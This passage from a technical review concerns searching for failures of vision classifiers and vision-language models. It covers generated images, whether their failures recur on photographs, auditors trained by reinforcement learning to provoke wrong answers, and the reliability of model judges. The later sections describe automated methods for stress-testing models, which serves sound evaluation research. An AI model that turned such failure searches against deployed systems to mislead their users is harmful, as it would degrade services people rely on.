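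But taking the steepest slope makes false discoveries likely when windows are small, and the method allows windows as small as five objects. Suppose five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last one. The slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold, even though one error is weak evidence of a trend. *GH-ESD* also tries a stricter test that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05.

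On its own benchmark, GESD, *GH-ESD* reports a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier work. The benchmark covers more than 12,000 images and took annotators 1,500 hours. Its creators replaced all errors outside the expert-defined slices with correct answers. A search of a developer's own photographs would have to handle such errors too.

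## Whether failures on generated images also occur on photographs

A developer can use photographs that fit a description to check a failure that a search found on generated images. *Carry-over* is the degree to which such failures also occur on photographs, and it involves four separate questions. For a slice $s$, let $g_s$ be the tested model's failure rate on generated images and $r_s$ its failure rate on photographs. Let $g_0$ and $r_0$ be the corresponding baseline failure rates.

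| Question | Condition | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same slice fail? | $r_s>r_0$ where $g_s>g_0$ | A developer deciding whether there is anything to repair |
| Does it fail at a similar rate? | $r_s\approx g_s$ | Someone deciding whether the model is safe enough to use |
| Do the slices rank in the same order? | $r_s>r_t$ where $g_s>g_t$ | A team with time to repair only the worst slices |
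| Do the models rank in the same order? | The same, for two models on one slice | A buyer choosing between models |

Slices that fail unusually often on generated images can also do so on photographs, and in the same order, but at very different rates. Suppose a model fails on 5% of the generated images in one slice and 10% in another, against a baseline of 1%. On matching photographs, it fails on 25% and 40%, against a baseline of 15%. Both slices are still above the baseline and in the same order, but their failure rates are 20 and 30 percentage points higher than the generated images suggested.

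### Flies and crayfish

Wiles and colleagues found their failures with one generator, Imagen. They then repeated the test on 30 images per description from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and 30 per description from Google Image Search. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would put at least this many of the errors in the group with the flower or the net. For flies in web photographs, where two of 60 were labelled "bee" and both showed a flower, it is

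$$p=\binom{30}{2}\Big/\binom{60}{2}=\frac{435}{1770}\approx0.25$$

| Images | Wrong label | Plain description | With flower or net | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies, DALL·E 2 | "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.001 |
| Flies, web photographs | "bee" | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.25 |
| Crayfish, DALL·E 2 | "chain-link fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.06 |
| Crayfish, web photographs | "chain-link fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.06 |

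Chance is a poor explanation for the nine bee predictions on the DALL·E 2 images, but the photographs are weaker evidence. Two errors are too few to settle the matter, because both would fall in the flower group by chance about a quarter of the time, however many photographs were tested. With 30 or more photographs in each group, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least five errors in the flower group if the other group has none.

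Still, all six errors in the two comparisons on photographs occurred in the groups with the flower or the net. If neither object made a difference, the probability of this would be only 0.246 × 0.056 ≈ 0.014. This is fairly good evidence that at least one of the two failures also occurs on photographs.

The error rates were higher on photographs than on Imagen's pictures. The classifier labeled flies on flowers as "bee" in 0.72% of generated images and 6.7% of photographs (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 22%). It labeled crayfish in nets as "chain-link fence" in 1.73% of generated images and 13.3% of photographs (95% confidence interval 4% to 31%). Both intervals lie entirely above the rates on generated images.

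The results also differed between the two other generators. With Stable Diffusion, adding the net raised errors on crayfish from 4 to 16 of 30 (p ≈ 0.001), but errors on flies rose only from 1 to 2. The Stable Diffusion results therefore clearly support the crayfish failure, while the DALL·E 2 results clearly support the fly failure.

The DALL·E 2 results also show that a wrong label can carry over more clearly than a higher error rate. Adding the flower changed nine answers to "bee", but the number of correct answers fell only from 18 to 14, which chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.22). Many of the flies without flowers had already received another wrong label.

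### Thirty-six more descriptions

Wiles and colleagues also tried the descriptions behind their 36 other confusions. They automatically downloaded the first 100 web images for each prompt and ran five ResNet-50s on them. For six of the 36 confusions, the added description raised the rate of the wrong label. For the other 30, no photograph received the wrong label, with or without the description.

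They suggest that 100 photographs were too few to reveal the failures. That is plausible for the many pairs with an error rate of about 1% on generated images. But six of the 30 pairs had error rates of 12.5% or more, including white, fluffy feather boas labelled "Maltese dog" (41.67%). At a rate of 12.5%, the probability of no such error in 100 photographs is $0.875^{100}$, or about two in a million.

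Either the failures that didn't recur are far weaker on photographs, or few of the downloaded photographs fitted the description. The second explanation is quite possible. For example, the classifier labelled 75% of generated images of white envelopes with a red dot as "ping-pong ball", but a web search may return few photographs of such envelopes. The test can't separate the two explanations, so it provides little evidence about whether these failures occur on photographs.

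Four of the six successful pairs show how the figures compare:

| Class, added description and wrong label | Generated images | Increase | Photographs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying, "hummingbird" | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 2,264 times | 1.10% → 10.31% | 9 times |
| Lighthouse, on a small island, "submarine" | 0.041% → 12.5% | 308 times | 0.38% → 2.68% | 7 times |
| Lighter, with a flame, "candle" | 5.37% → 41.67% | 8 times | 0.65% → 2.63% | 4 times |
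| African chameleon, orange and white, "agama" | 0.15% → 1.01% | 7 times | 1.70% → 4.35% | 3 times |

*Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) proposes a simple score for the agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairwise comparisons that come out the same way on synthetic and real data. The score was designed for ranking algorithms, but it works equally well for $m$ slices:

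$$A=\frac{\text{pairs of slices in the same order on both kinds of image}}{m(m-1)/2}$$

When the four slices are ranked by failure rate, only one of the six pairs of slices has the same order on generated images as on photographs, while chance would give three on average. Lit lighters have the highest failure rate on generated images and the lowest on photographs. When the slices are ranked by the factor by which the description multiplied the failure rate, all six pairs have the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

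Four slices are too few for a conclusion, particularly when some of the photograph rates are based on a handful of errors. But there is reason to expect this pattern, because comparing each slice to its own baseline removes some of the distortion when a generator makes a whole class easier or harder than photographs do.

### Orange minivans

Metzen and colleagues also tested their best-known failure on photographs. They searched LAION-5B for small orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest, then filtered the best matches by hand and kept 16. Each of their five classifiers labelled between six and eight of the 16 photographs as "snowplow".

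They give no figure for photographs of ordinary minivans, but it is hard to believe that any of these classifiers would mistake 40% of those for snowplows, so the failure very probably also occurs on photographs. Its rate is much less certain, because six errors in 16 photographs are compatible with any rate from 15% to 65%.

ConvNeXt-B still did better than VGG16 on the photographs, but by much less than on generated images. On generated images, VGG16 answered "snowplow" 25% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 1% of the time. On the 16 photographs, VGG16 made this error eight times and ConvNeXt-B six times. If ConvNeXt-B's true error rate on photographs were also 1%, the chance of six or more errors in 16 would be less than one in 100 million.

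The two sets of images may show slightly different slices. CLIP's best matches among billions of pictures are likely to be very orange vehicles in a lot of snow, while Stable Diffusion often generated a side view when the prompt specified a rear view. The photographs may therefore be harder to classify, which would explain the higher failure rates for all the classifiers, but not why the best one lost nearly all its advantage. Perhaps ConvNeXt-B handles snow and orange paint well only when the rest of the picture is as uncluttered as a generated one.

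### Ordinary photographs are often harder

The baselines also differ. Wiles and colleagues' ResNet-50 failed on 8% to 18% of ImageNet's test photographs of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, but on less than 1% of the generated ones. These rates may not use the same definition of an error. For generated images, they counted an error only if none of the classifier's top three labels was the right class or a close relative. They don't state the rule for photographs. A ResNet-50 they trained got 24% of ImageNet photographs wrong when judged by its top label alone, so the 8% to 18% could easily be top-label error rates.

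Comparing rates for a single wrong label avoids most of this problem, since "snowplow" is wrong for a jeep under either rule. The ResNet-50s gave that label to 5.84% of web photographs of jeeps, and Wiles and colleagues' main network gave it to 0.30% of generated jeeps. The baseline rate was higher on photographs than on generated images for five of the six pairs that recurred, all except lighters. But these pairs are a biased selection, because they are the ones in which photographs produced any errors.

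A larger comparison by Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, points the same way. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on pictures from generators released between 2022 and 2025. The newer the generator, the easier its pictures tended to be for the classifier. They explain this with two measurements in CLIP's image space:

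- *Density* counts how many generated pictures fall close to real photographs.
- *Coverage* is the share of photographs that have at least one generated picture nearby.

When prompted with only a class name, many generators had high density but low coverage. Their images mostly showed typical views, and many kinds of photograph had no similar generated image. Prompting with detailed captions increased coverage.

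A better generator can therefore make the plain-prompt baseline of a failure search less realistic. A search that starts from plain pictures will also find fewer errors to learn from. Prompts that name several attributes should be less affected, but the detailed captions in this experiment described real photographs, and someone testing a rare slice usually doesn't have photographs of it.

Artificial images can be easier or harder for models than photographs, depending on how they are made. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models which objects two pictures share. Most models did worse on scenes rendered with a game engine than on photographs. But the rendered scenes also had unusual backgrounds and objects of the wrong relative size, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rendering from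 that of strange scenes.

### Roads and patients

Studies of driving and medical models have compared results on artificial and real images condition by condition, though few of them used text-to-image generators.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested segmentation models on photographs with artificial effects such as snow, fog or extra brightness, and compared the scores with those on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad weather and at night. Models that did well on average across all the effects also did well on ACDC, and the paper concludes that researchers therefore need not photograph such conditions. But the correlation was strong for artificial snow and weak for fog and brightness. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports the same pattern but concludes, more cautiously, that the artificial effects need improvement. For someone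 looking for systematic failures, the individual conditions matter more than the average, and a model chosen for its results in artificial fog might do no better than others in real fog.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) used generated images instead of added effects. It found that these images help to judge which models are more robust under real changes of conditions, especially large ones. This is encouraging for ranking models, but it doesn't establish their failure rates. For objects the models had never encountered, the most realistic insertions gave the best estimates, and selecting them took some human work.

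In medicine, *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) comes close to directly testing whether failures on generated images also occur on photographs. It measured the share of melanomas that three classifiers detected in real and generated images, broken down by patients' sex, age group and skin type. The trends were similar, and for skin type the classifiers ranked in the same order on both kinds of image. Two rankings of three classifiers would match by chance one time in six, so the ranking alone is weak evidence.

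The paper also recommends a precaution that applies to any failure search. Before comparing groups, a tester should check that the classifier works reasonably well on generated images resembling its training data. If it doesn't, differences between groups may reflect how the classifier performs on generated images rather than how it performs on real patients.

Simulators allow a cleaner version of this test because their users set attributes directly instead of asking for them in a prompt. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset* (2023) describes a detector trained on 410 real mammograms and tested on simulated ones. In most settings, it did worst on dense breast tissue and best on fatty tissue, as in clinical practice. *S-SYNTH* (2024) found similar trends by skin colour and lesion size on simulated and real skin images. Because doctors already knew about these weaknesses, the results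 show that simulated images can reproduce a known order of difficulty among slices, but not how often a newly discovered failure on simulated images would also occur on real ones.

For ordinary images, the closest thing to a slice-by-slice correlation is in Zhang and colleagues' test of text-based prediction. Results on 20 generated images per slice correlated with results on the datasets' own images at 0.53 to 0.59. The test used a generator from 2022 and deliberately planted failures.

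### Evidence from training

Much of the research on the gap between generated and real images is about whether a model trained on generated images works on photographs. A failure search instead tests a model that is already trained, usually on photographs. The training research can therefore suggest where generated images differ from real ones, but it doesn't show whether failures on generated images also occur on photographs.

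Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to do worse on photographs. In a smaller experiment with object detectors, average precision on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 11.9 with training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) to 3.1 with training pictures from Qwen-Image (2025). Detectors trained on photographs scored 20.2. The gap was much wider for classifiers given only small patches of texture than for classifiers given only the shapes in the scene. If the same holds when generated pictures are used for testing, failures caused by a misleading background should carry over to photographs more often than failures that depend on fur or fabric.

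In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied how error rates on generated pictures relate to those on photographs. They had a vision-language model caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, gave the captions to four recent generators, and trained 90 different networks on the generated pictures alone. For each generator, networks that made fewer errors on generated test pictures also tended to make fewer on photographs. The squared correlation reached 0.92 for Qwen-Image, the generator whose pictures were the worst training material for Adamkiewicz and colleagues' detectors. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, but together they suggest that a generator can be good for ranking models even if error rates on its pictures don't match those on photographs well.

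A high correlation across 90 networks is easier to get when some of the networks are very weak, because the error rates then vary widely. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that one classifier's large lead over another on a rare slice will carry over to photographs, as in the minivan example.

Odunlami and colleagues also prove that low error on generated images can't by itself guarantee low error on photographs. The underlying idea can be adapted to testing. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probability densities of an image $x$ among the photographs and the generated images of a slice, and suppose that the correct label depends only on the image. If $P(x)/Q(x)$ is never larger than some number $M$, then

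$$r_s=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,[f(x)\neq y]\right]\le M\,g_s$$

With $M=10$, a failure rate of 1% on generated images would mean a failure rate of at most 10% on photographs. For ConvNeXt-B on the orange minivans, $M$ would have to be about 15 even at the lower end of the confidence interval. If the photographs include a kind of image that the generator never makes, no finite $M$ exists, so there is no bound. Bounding false alarms requires a limit on the opposite ratio, $Q(x)/P(x)$, and no such limit exists if the generator makes images that no camera produces.

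Odunlami and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs from generated pictures, and it succeeded almost perfectly. They then built a worst case by training a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. It was wrong on as few as 0.5% of generated pictures and on 99.25% of photographs. Nobody would train such a classifier by accident, and the 90 ordinary networks did far better. But the example shows that whether results on generated pictures carry over to photographs depends on how a network happens to generalise, so testers have to measure it.

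Wiles and colleagues retrained a vision transformer with 5% of each batch made up of generated images it had misclassified. Its accuracy on held-out failures of the same kind rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 82.6% to 82.1%. The network may have learned to handle flies on flowers and jeeps in snow, or it may have learned only to handle images generated by Imagen. Testing it on photographs of the same scenes would distinguish between these explanations. Overall ImageNet accuracy can't, because rare scenes barely affect it.

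### Designing a better test

Each of the direct tests lacks enough photographs, a baseline, or a check that the photographs fit the description. A sound test requires deciding several things before seeing the model's results on photographs.

Researchers should test the search's top finds, for example the worst 20, and 20 slices drawn at random from the same design domain. If 14 of the 20 finds fail on photographs but 12 of the random slices do too, the search has added little, even though 70% of its finds were confirmed. Including random slices also makes the correlation between failure rates on generated images and on photographs more meaningful, since the finds all have high failure rates on generated images. Researchers should also report how many slices they dropped from each group because they were too rare to photograph.

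**Which generated rates to use.** The failure rates measured during the search are too high for the slices it ranks highest, so $g_s$ should be measured on new generated images of every slice. Using a second generator also helps to separate the model's failures from peculiarities of the first generator. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), which concerns models trained on synthetic data, found that evaluation on data from the same generator favoured complex models that had copied the generator's mistakes. Evaluation on several separately generated datasets ranked the models much as real data did.

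People who don't know the model's predictions, or which slices were flagged as failures, should confirm that each collected photograph shows the object and the property. They should also remove duplicates and any image the model was trained on. The baseline photographs should come from the same source, be found with the same kind of query, pass the same checks, and differ only in lacking the property. For example, flies on flowers from a nature magazine and flies without flowers from a pest-control website would make a poor comparison. The same definition of an error has to apply to all the images.

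**How many photographs to collect.** Vision models often have a higher baseline failure rate on photographs than on generated images, which makes an increase over that baseline harder to detect. The table gives the approximate number of photographs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in one planned comparison at the 5% significance level.

| Excess over the baseline | Baseline of 5% | Baseline of 16% |
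|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 46 | 72 |
| 10 points | 137 | 256 |
| 5 points | 431 | 942 |

Slices of the same class can share one set of baseline photographs. Forty slices with 100 photographs each would mean checking 4,000 photographs plus the baselines, which is a lot, but less checking than Hendrycks and colleagues did for ImageNet-A. With 100 photographs per slice, the test would detect most slices whose failure rate is 20 percentage points above the baseline, but miss many that are 5 points above it.

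Researchers should report a confidence interval for the precision among the top-ranked slices, because 14 confirmed slices out of 20 are compatible with a true precision from 46% to 88%. They should also decide in advance how large an excess over the baseline failure rate counts as confirmation, and correct for the number of slices tested. To compare the order of slices on generated images with their order on photographs, they can report the agreement score $A$ or a correlation, calculated once for the failure rates and once for the excess over the baseline.

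Small samples lower the measured correlation between slices' failure rates on generated images and on photographs. Suppose the true failure rates average 20% across slices, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each slice's rate is the same on both kinds of image. With 16 images of each kind per slice, random error adds almost as much variation as the real differences between slices, and the expected correlation is only about 0.52. With 100 of each, it is about 0.87. A correlation near 0.5 might therefore mean that failure rates on generated images differ from those on photographs, or that they match perfectly but were measured with too few images.

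If a failure doesn't occur on photographs, researchers can help to explain why by passing the photographs through the generator's image encoder and decoder, which keeps the scene intact but changes fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs processed this way and tested them on unprocessed ones. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to about 37% when the classifiers received only fine detail. If the model under study starts to fail on processed photographs of a slice, the generator's rendering is probably the cause. If it still succeeds, the generated scenes must differ from the photographed ones.

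Researchers cannot use existing photographs to confirm failures on scenes that nobody has photographed, and these are the scenes for which a generator is most useful. Sometimes they can stage the scene, as Vendrow and colleagues did with an empty plate in the grass, but other scenes, such as an orange minivan in a snowy forest, would cost more to stage.

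## Searching for failures of models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and text, usually a question, and returns text. For example, we can give it a photograph of a fly on a flower and ask what the insect is or how many petals are visible. A slice is therefore a set of image–question pairs, such as photographs of flowers with the question "Is there a bee in this image?", and a failure hypothesis has to describe both the images and the questions.

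Let $M(x,q)$ be the tested model's answer to question $q$ about image $x$, and let $A(x,q)$ be the set of acceptable answers. The model fails if

$$M(x,q)\notin A(x,q)$$

In a search for a classifier's failures, the correct label comes from a dataset or from the prompt that produced the image. For a new question, nobody has written down $A(x,q)$, which may include many wordings, such as "a fly" and "It looks like a housefly". A person or a program, called the *judge*, therefore has to decide whether the question has an answer, what the answer is and whether the model's text matches it.

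Ross and colleagues test whether models can identify the objects that two pictures share. They don't need a judge because they know what each scene contains and the tested model picks from a fixed list. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, chose exactly the right set for 35% of the pairs. The method gives clear results but covers only one type of question, and even on that type, human annotators agreed only 84% of the time on a sample of 100.

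### Texts that CLIP confuses

If two inputs call for different outputs but get the same one, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this principle, which they call erroneous agreement, to find errors without knowing any correct answers. Their system, MultiMon, examines CLIP's text network, which many image generators of the time used to process prompts. It works in three steps:

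1. It compares all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions. Among the pairs that another text model, DistilRoBERTa, rates as different (a cosine below 0.7), it keeps the 150 that CLIP rates as most similar.
2. GPT-4 reads these pairs and names general patterns, such as ignoring the difference between "a few" and "many".
3. GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each pattern. A pair counts as a success for the search if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

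GPT-4 named 14 patterns, and for 12 of them at least half of the new pairs succeeded. Language models that had to guess the patterns without the pairs from the first step found only two of the 14, so most of the patterns came from the data.

Two sentences with similar vectors can still produce correct images. Tong and colleagues therefore generated images for 100 new pairs from MultiMon and for 100 pairs from a version of it that had started with random sentences. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which version each pair came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others.

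These tests concern image generators, but the principle also applies to models that answer questions. If a model's image network gives two pictures nearly the same vector, the model will tend to give the same answer when asked about a difference between them. A judge must still decide whether two inputs require different outputs, since some pairs, such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house", do not.

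### Objects that are not in the picture

DASH (Augustin et al., 2025) looks for photographs on which the model answers yes to the fixed question "Can you see a … in this image?" although the object is absent. It uses an object detector, OWLv2, to check for the object.

The search starts in one of two ways. In the first, a language model, Llama 3.1, writes 50 descriptions per object of scenes that might suggest the object but don't contain it. The second starts from the same descriptions but adjusts the generator's text input $C$ to minimise

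$$-\log p_M\bigl(\text{yes}\mid x(C)\bigr)-\log\bigl(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid x(C))\bigr)$$

Here $x(C)$ is the generated picture, $p_M$ is the tested model's probability of answering "yes" and $p_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term rewards pictures that mislead the tested model, and the second stops the optimisation from succeeding by drawing the object.

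DASH uses each description or generated picture as a query to retrieve 20 photographs from Re-LAION-5B. It discards a photograph if the detector finds the object in it or if the tested model correctly answers no. For each remaining photograph, it retrieves 50 similar ones, repeats both checks and clusters the photographs that pass. DASH uses the generated pictures only as queries, so every failure it reports is on a photograph.

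For 380 objects and three models (PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT), DASH found more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 photographs. On PaliGemma, the optimised pictures led to 3,895 clusters and the written descriptions to 1,892. The descriptions mostly led to understandable errors, such as detecting a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) on an empty mountainside. The optimised pictures also led to errors few people would have predicted, such as detecting a leopard in photographs of beads.

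Most failures were specific to some models. Only 15% of the photographs found for PaliGemma using optimised pictures also misled the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. Each cluster contains only photographs on which the tested model failed, so its size doesn't show how often the model fails on similar photographs.

For each object, Augustin and colleagues inspected ten photographs that DASH had found for PaliGemma, to check the detector. The object was present in 5.2% of the photographs, and 7.8% were ambiguous, for example because a flat surface might be a coffee table. They also inspected the images behind 137 of PaliGemma's apparent errors on POPE, an older benchmark that relies on COCO's annotations. Of these images, 25.5% contained the supposedly absent object and 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half of the apparent errors were real. DASH does better because it discards a photograph even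 if the detector has only low confidence that the object is present. But it misses photographs on which the detector makes the same mistake as the tested model.

### Rewarding disagreement

A search with one fixed question can't reveal whether a model has trouble counting or reading clocks. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, instead trained a small vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, to write the questions. In their system, AuditDM, this *auditor* takes an image and writes a question about it, a caption for generating a new image, or an instruction for editing the original. AuditDM then gives the resulting image and question to the tested model and a group of reference models. The auditor's reward is 1 if the tested model's answer differs in meaning from the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

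The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts with one another. If $s_k$ is the reward of attempt $k$, its score is

$$\hat A_k=\frac{s_k-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts cause a disagreement, those two score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, and training makes attempts like the first two more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the auditor learns nothing from them.

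When models disagree on a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a question is probably answerable if the reference models agree on it, and that the tested model is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong. The auditor learns only from cases where the reference models agree with one another and the tested model gives a different answer.

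In the main experiment, AuditDM and an untrained auditor with carefully written prompts each produced 20,000 image–question pairs to test PaliGemma 2 3B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people checked disagreements. PaliGemma 2 3B was wrong on 91.1% of AuditDM's pairs and 21.4% of the untrained auditor's. As with steered pictures, the 91.1% does not measure how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

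Liu and colleagues also checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found that 81.3% were real failures, 11.5% were ambiguous questions for which both answers were acceptable, and 7.2% were questions that the image couldn't answer. The 81.3% is hard to reconcile with the 91.1%, because real errors should be at least as common among disagreements as among all pairs. The two tests may have used different auditors, or Gemini and GPT-5 may have answered some ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which then counted as errors. The manual check also had no category for questions on which only the tested model was right, so it barely tests the second assumption.

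The auditor's questions showed that the 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, although better overall, did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version on counting, colours and absent objects. Average benchmark scores had not shown this. But such a search takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 4B, training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 H100 processors, and generating the data took another 63 hours.

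### Rewarding wrong answers

In their 2026 work, Jain and colleagues reward a question only if another model, the *verifier*, finds that the question is valid and the tested model's answer is wrong. A *questioner*, in most experiments Qwen2.5-VL-3B, looks at a photograph from COCO and writes two questions. The verifier, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, sets $V=1$ if a question is grammatical, stands alone, requires the image and has one clear answer. It sets $C=1$ if the tested model answers correctly. Otherwise, these values are 0. The reward is

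$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C)-\lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights. The second part penalises invalid questions. The two $\delta$ terms encourage variety:

- $\delta_{\text{meaning}}$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the question and the most similar one that the tested model has already got wrong on the same image.
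- $\delta_{\text{wording}}$ is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. If nine of them begin with "How many", the next one gets only 0.1.

Without the $\delta$ terms, the tested model failed on 66.7% of the valid questions, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates. Adding these terms lowered the failure rate to 47.6% and made the questions more varied. A search can therefore reach a higher failure rate by repeatedly finding the same weakness.

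Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, judged the final results. The 47.6% compares with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues also claim 16% more failures than the best baseline (126 against 109), but these figures count the different skills that the questions required, such as reading signs, even if the tested model answered every question about a skill correctly. The comparison of 47.6% with 39.9% is therefore better.

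The failure rate also depends on which model generates the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29.4% of questions from the 3B questioner and 39.0% of those from a 7B questioner. Signs, logos and labels were difficult for all three tested models, but the failure rate for spotting fine differences fell from 58% for the smallest model to 12% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Crowd workers agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid and on 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether an answer was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement. But Gemini judged about 83% of the questions valid, and if people accepted the same share, chance alone would produce 72% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.3. For wrong answers, it would be about 0.5 if roughly half the answers were wrong. The advantage over the baseline may still be real if Gemini is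 equally reliable for both methods' questions. However, the questioner's questions became more complicated during training (one asked for a traffic light "south-west" of a stop sign), and such questions are probably harder for Gemini to judge too.

Other searches vary the question or the choice of images. *FuzzingRL* (2026) gives its question generator eight strategies, one of which adds a plausible detail that the image doesn't support. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a search for the weaknesses of a small model that runs on a user's device. To choose an image source, the search gives 35% of the weight to even exploration and 65% to the sources with the highest failure rates so far. Besides wrong answers, it found refusals and gibberish arithmetic, which were not on the initial list of suspected weaknesses and would not appear in a multiple-choice test.

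### How a wrong judge creates false discoveries

Suppose the tested model answers a share $f$ of the questions wrongly. The judge recognises a share $d$ of these errors but also rejects a share $a$ of the correct answers. The share of reported failures that are real is

$$\frac{f\,d}{f\,d+(1-f)\,a}$$

If a judge on yes/no questions compares the tested model's answer with a reference that is wrong 5% of the time, and the reference's errors are unrelated to the tested model's, then $d=0.95$ and $a=0.05$.

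| Tested model's error rate | Share of reported failures that are real |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 28% |

When the tested model is more accurate than the reference, most disagreements are the reference's errors, so it is risky to apply AuditDM's 81.3% to stronger models. Errors shared by the two models lower $d$.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, measured how much searching for failures raises the share of wrong reference answers. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the annotations of COCO and GQA, another set of labelled photographs, and collected those that Qwen3-VL-8B apparently got wrong. One author examined 100 of these apparent failures. Only 45 were real errors, while 37 had a wrong reference answer and 18 were ambiguous. In a sample of pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed, the reference disagreed with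 a person on 17% of the pairs the person could answer. The search roughly doubled the share of wrong references, because a correct answer counts as a failure whenever the reference is wrong.

Qi and Wang then used a committee of Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Seed2.1 Pro. Each model answered the questions without seeing the reference answers, and the committee kept a failure only if a majority agreed with the reference answers to both questions. Of the 100 examined failures, it kept 35, of which 30 were real. It rejected all but one of the failures with wrong reference answers, but also 15 of the 45 real errors, perhaps partly because its models shared some of the tested model's weaknesses. These figures may overstate the committee's accuracy, since Qi and Wang calibrated it on the same 100 failures.

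Training on the false discoveries harmed the model. When Qi and Wang retrained it without the committee's filter, its accuracy on negated questions about absent objects fell from 88% to 4%. None of their development benchmarks revealed the problem.

Model judges also overlook errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as calling a pictured dalmatian "a labrador", in more than 4,000 otherwise good answers and images. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges. In some settings, the judges missed more than half of the errors. They were most reliable when comparing a good answer with a faulty one and least reliable when scoring a single answer. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. A failure search usually has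 only one answer to judge, so it can't easily use the more reliable comparison.

### An easier task for the judge

A search can simplify the judge's task by starting from a question with a known answer. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) takes a question that the tested model answers correctly and alters the image, the wording or both. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, sees the original question and its answer and decides whether that answer still holds. It then sees the tested model's output for the first time and decides whether the output is wrong.

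The judge confirmed as failures 81.7% of the 148,314 outputs that no longer matched the reference. In another 14.8% of cases, the alteration had changed the correct answer. A further 2.1% of the inputs made no sense or left the judge undecided, and 1.4% of the outputs were correct but worded differently from the reference. Without the judge, about a fifth of the reported failures would have been false. Graduate students who checked samples agreed with 89% to 95% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task and the kind of failure.

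VLTest also tests each change alone to show that a failure requires both. In one example, it changed the shading of some doughnuts and replaced "What color are the donuts?" with "Which color do these donuts have?". The model still answered "brown" after either change alone but "yellow" after both. "Brown" may not have been the only acceptable answer once the shading changed.

Duan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 112 and 250 of every 1,000 pairs of changes caused a confirmed failure that neither change caused alone. The larger Qwen3-VL had 20% to 29% fewer such failures than the smaller one. Each of the two commercial models sometimes gave different answers to the same input, so Duan and colleagues repeated each relevant question five times and required a majority. The failures found are mostly single cases around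 individual test questions, and Duan and colleagues had to sort 180 examples by hand to find common types.

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) checks altered inputs differently, by having people attempt the model's task of locating an object in the image. This shows whether the task is still possible.

The table compares the results of the manual checks. They involve different models and questions, so they don't rank the judges.

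| Source of the correct answer | Reported failures checked | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| COCO annotations (POPE) | 137 | 52% |
| COCO and GQA annotations | 100 | 45% |
| The same, confirmed by three models | 35 | 86% |
| Object detector (DASH) | 3,800 | 87% |
| Agreement among other models (AuditDM) | 1,000 | 81% |
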